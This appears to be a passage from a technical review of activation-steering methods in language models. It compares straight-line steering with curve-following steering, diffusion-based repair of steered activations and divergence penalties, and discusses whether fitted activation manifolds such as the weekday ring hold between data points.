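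$$d_H(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\|$$

They fit the second spline through these square-root vectors.

To steer from Monday to Thursday, they replace the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path between the two averages. One path is a straight line and the other follows the activation curve. They then add up how far the outputs stray from the behaviour curve $\mathcal M_y$:

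$$E=\int_0^1 \min_{q\in\mathcal M_y}\left(-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\right)dt$$

Along the curve, probability moved through Tuesday and then Wednesday. On the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They searched for activations that would make the output follow the behaviour curve, then measured how well the resulting path matched the activation curve. The table gives each result for the method that follows the curve, then for a straight line.

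| Concept | Correlation with distance along the behaviour curve | Departure of outputs, E | Match to the activation curve, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99, 0.89 | 0.34, 0.93 | 0.77, 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89, 0.53 | 0.36, 1.09 | 0.75, 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999, 0.71 | 2.42, 6.95 | 0.78, 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999, 0.36 | 5.21, 13.49 | 0.47, 0.24 |

The first column is the least informative. If we label 26 random vectors in a high-dimensional space A to Z and join them in order, neighbours are all about equally far apart, so the distance along the curve from C to Q is about 14 equal steps. A second curve through 26 unrelated random vectors would have almost the same distances, so the two sets of distances would correlate almost perfectly. Correlations of 0.999 are therefore close to what the fitting procedure produces by itself.

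The steering results are better evidence because the fit does not determine how the network responds. On average, the straight line's outputs strayed 2.8 times as far as the curve's. However, the curve from Monday to Thursday has an advantage because it passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where ordinary outputs are likely. Testing a path of straight segments through the same averages would show whether the smooth arcs between them add anything. In the reverse experiment, R² is calculated only in the directions in which the activation curve extends, so it does not measure movement in other directions.

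The method also works with surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B long lists of words generated by a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, and fitted a surface to the resulting activations. Moving along one axis of the surface changed the model's position on the grid in one direction and hardly changed it in the other.

They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The decoded car blurred along a straight path between two positions but moved smoothly up the hill along the fitted curve. These frames are more useful evidence than the reported correlation of 0.99 between distances on the activation and behaviour curves. The study computed this network's "behaviour" from each activation's distance to the averages that define the activation curve, so the two sets of distances are not independent.

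#### Beliefs about a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues applied curve-following to a continuous quantity. They gave Llama 3.2 lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Across distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the model's activations formed a curve.

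They then tried to move the model's mean from 300 to 500 without changing the standard deviation. A step halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700 gave the right mean but a much larger standard deviation. Following a spline through the averages kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. Checking only the mean would have missed the problem. An equal mixture of the two original distributions also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is about 224.

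A wide output doesn't prove that the steered activation was unnatural, though. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. The model therefore passes through high-spread states on ordinary inputs. Straight-line steering missed its target, but Sarfati and colleagues' comparison with the constant-spread curve can't show whether it also left the natural distribution.

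Steering with a family of linear probes, whose direction changes with the mean, preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500. Sarfati and colleagues also fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, and added them to predict the activations for other combinations of the two. The predictions did not match the average activations they recorded for those combinations, so two well-fitted curves are evidently not enough to find the surface that contains them.

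### Projecting with a generative model

Using a generative model of activations avoids having to choose a curve. Luo and colleagues use their diffusion model to repair an activation after steering. They rescale each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, mix the result equally with random noise, and use the model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise erases fine detail, and the model replaces it with values typical of natural activations. More noise allows a larger correction but erases more of the original activation, including the intended edit.

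Repairing the activations improved steering with SAE latents, with the difference between two average activations, and with vectors for personality traits. At the same fluency, as judged by another language model, text generated with repaired activations expressed the intended concept more strongly. In one comparison using an "evil" persona, steering at a strength of 3 with repair had the same fluency score as steering at a strength of 2 without it. Repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

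Fluent output shows that the repair is useful, but doesn't show that the steered model uses its normal mechanism. The diffusion model also processes each token separately, without the original activation as input, so it can return a vector that is typical of web text in general but wrong for the current sentence. Luo and colleagues suggest adding that input.

### Adding a penalty for divergence

Searches such as DAS can include closeness to natural data in their training objective. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. Suppose a patch should produce an activation in which one variable has the value u and another has the value w. They average natural activations from inputs that have both values, call the average $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, and penalise the patched activation $\hat h$ for differing from it:

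$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CL}}=\tfrac12\|\hat h-h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|^2-\tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{\mathrm{CL}}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|}$$

The full objective is $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DAS}}+\epsilon\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CL}}$, where ε sets the penalty's strength. In the 7-billion-parameter model used earlier to measure divergence, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations without lowering intervention accuracy.

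A modified version applies the loss only to the part of the activation that represents each variable. Grant and colleagues tested it on synthetic activations with two meaningful dimensions, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes. They trained one search only on the network's answers and another only on the modified loss:

| Training objective | Earth mover's distance | Intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
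| Network's answers | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Modified CL loss | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The second search matched the first in accuracy without using the network's answers. It also did better when Grant and colleagues trained it on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 results, higher divergence in training correlated with lower accuracy on the new classes (R² = 0.73). The choice of objective could have affected both, so this doesn't establish that divergence caused the errors.

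The penalty assumes that researchers know which inputs share a variable's value, but that labelling comes from the hypothesis they are testing. The penalty also uses an average as its target, so it can pull activations off a curved manifold.

Grant and colleagues warn that less divergence from natural data reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out. When Liu and Chen planted such pathways, the misleading successes were often the ones closest to natural data, which supports the warning. Their penalty on unnatural activity in later layers addresses the risk more directly.

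### Does the fitted shape exist between the data points?

A spline can be fitted through the seven weekday averages whether or not the model uses any of the points between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the arcs between the averages in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. The order of the days, at least, does not come from the fit, because the shortest closed route through the seven averages followed calendar order in every case. The chance of this happening at random is 1 in 360 for each case.

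The arcs did much worse. Gupta and colleagues steered an activation a, whose own day has the average $c_s$, to the position u on the fitted ring σ by setting

$$x=a+\sigma(u)-c_s$$

When they steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, gave a smoother response. But few layers remain after layer 28, so a smooth change in the activation passes almost directly into the output. A smooth response there is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything between Monday and Tuesday.

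The model's sensitivity to small changes was also lowest at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended outward from the ring like spokes. Part of this pattern came from the tokens for weekday names, although a weaker version remained without them. Gupta and colleagues treat low sensitivity as a sign of natural activations, and acknowledge that this is not certain. Their searches for inputs that fill the arcs are more direct:

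- **Time of day.** Early hours moved a day's activation slightly towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02. An equally long step in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.
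- **Uncertainty.** Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved activations inward along one day's spoke and not around the ring. At an even split between the days, the average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller.
- **Web text.** Activations for the same day varied widely between passages. Most of this variation came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues removed that shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

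For weekdays, a path along the fitted ring leaves natural data between one day and the next. This may not hold for other concepts, since weekdays are discrete. Means of 350 or 450 do occur in ordinary prompts, so researchers could test the curve in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment directly. They could fit it to every second mean and compare it with activations recorded at the means they skipped.

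Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the order of a concept's values in advance. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) partly removes this requirement by learning the activation manifold without labels, but it still evaluates the outputs against the same kind of behaviour curve. A learned manifold can also cross a gap between clusters, so it needs the same check for natural inputs along the path.

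### Features that always occur together

If two features always have the same value in natural data, no natural activation has one without the other. A method therefore has to use test points outside the natural data to separate them.

Correlation causes a milder version of this problem. Avitan and colleagues erased 40 attributes from activations for photographs of faces. MANCE++ stayed within the stricter of two limits on lost accuracy for 39 attributes when the control attributes were the ones least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. The most correlated controls for "male" included "wearing lipstick", with an absolute correlation of about 0.80.

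The best remedy is to find or write inputs that have one feature without the other, such as photographs of men wearing lipstick. This widens the range of test inputs while keeping them natural. Where no such inputs exist, *Representation in large language models* (2025) suggests training a probe for the second feature and checking whether it still works after editing the first. That test shows whether the edit was selective, but the edited activation is still one the network never produces.

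### Rare but real inputs

An estimate of the manifold reflects the data used to make it. Gupta and colleagues estimated their ring from short templates. Activations from web text scattered around such rings by 0.65 of the radius, nearly as much as the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Their formula adds the difference between two points on the ring to each activation, which preserves these real differences between passages, whereas moving every activation onto the ring would erase them.

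Luo and colleagues' diffusion model can also alter natural activations. Adding noise to unedited activations and then repairing them raised the loss of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.051. It raised the loss of the instruction-tuned version, whose activations were not in the diffusion model's training data, by 0.086. Both increases are well below those from an SAE (0.198 and 0.222), but the larger increase for the instruction-tuned version shows that the correction is less faithful on unfamiliar activations.

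Researchers can test how much the method distorts unedited activations from rare inputs, such as unusual languages or computer code, by measuring how far it moves them. Adding those inputs to the reference data should help, although a rare type of text may never provide enough neighbours for a good local estimate.

### Questions about behaviour off the data

Some experiments, such as tests of deliberate tampering, need unnatural points. A developer who plans to steer a model strongly also needs to know how it behaves at that strength. Grant and colleagues add that a researcher may want to change a direction that supposedly has no effect, to check that it has none. Gupta and colleagues had to test points well inside and outside the ring to map the spokes. Limiting these experiments to natural activations would exclude the behaviour they are meant to measure.
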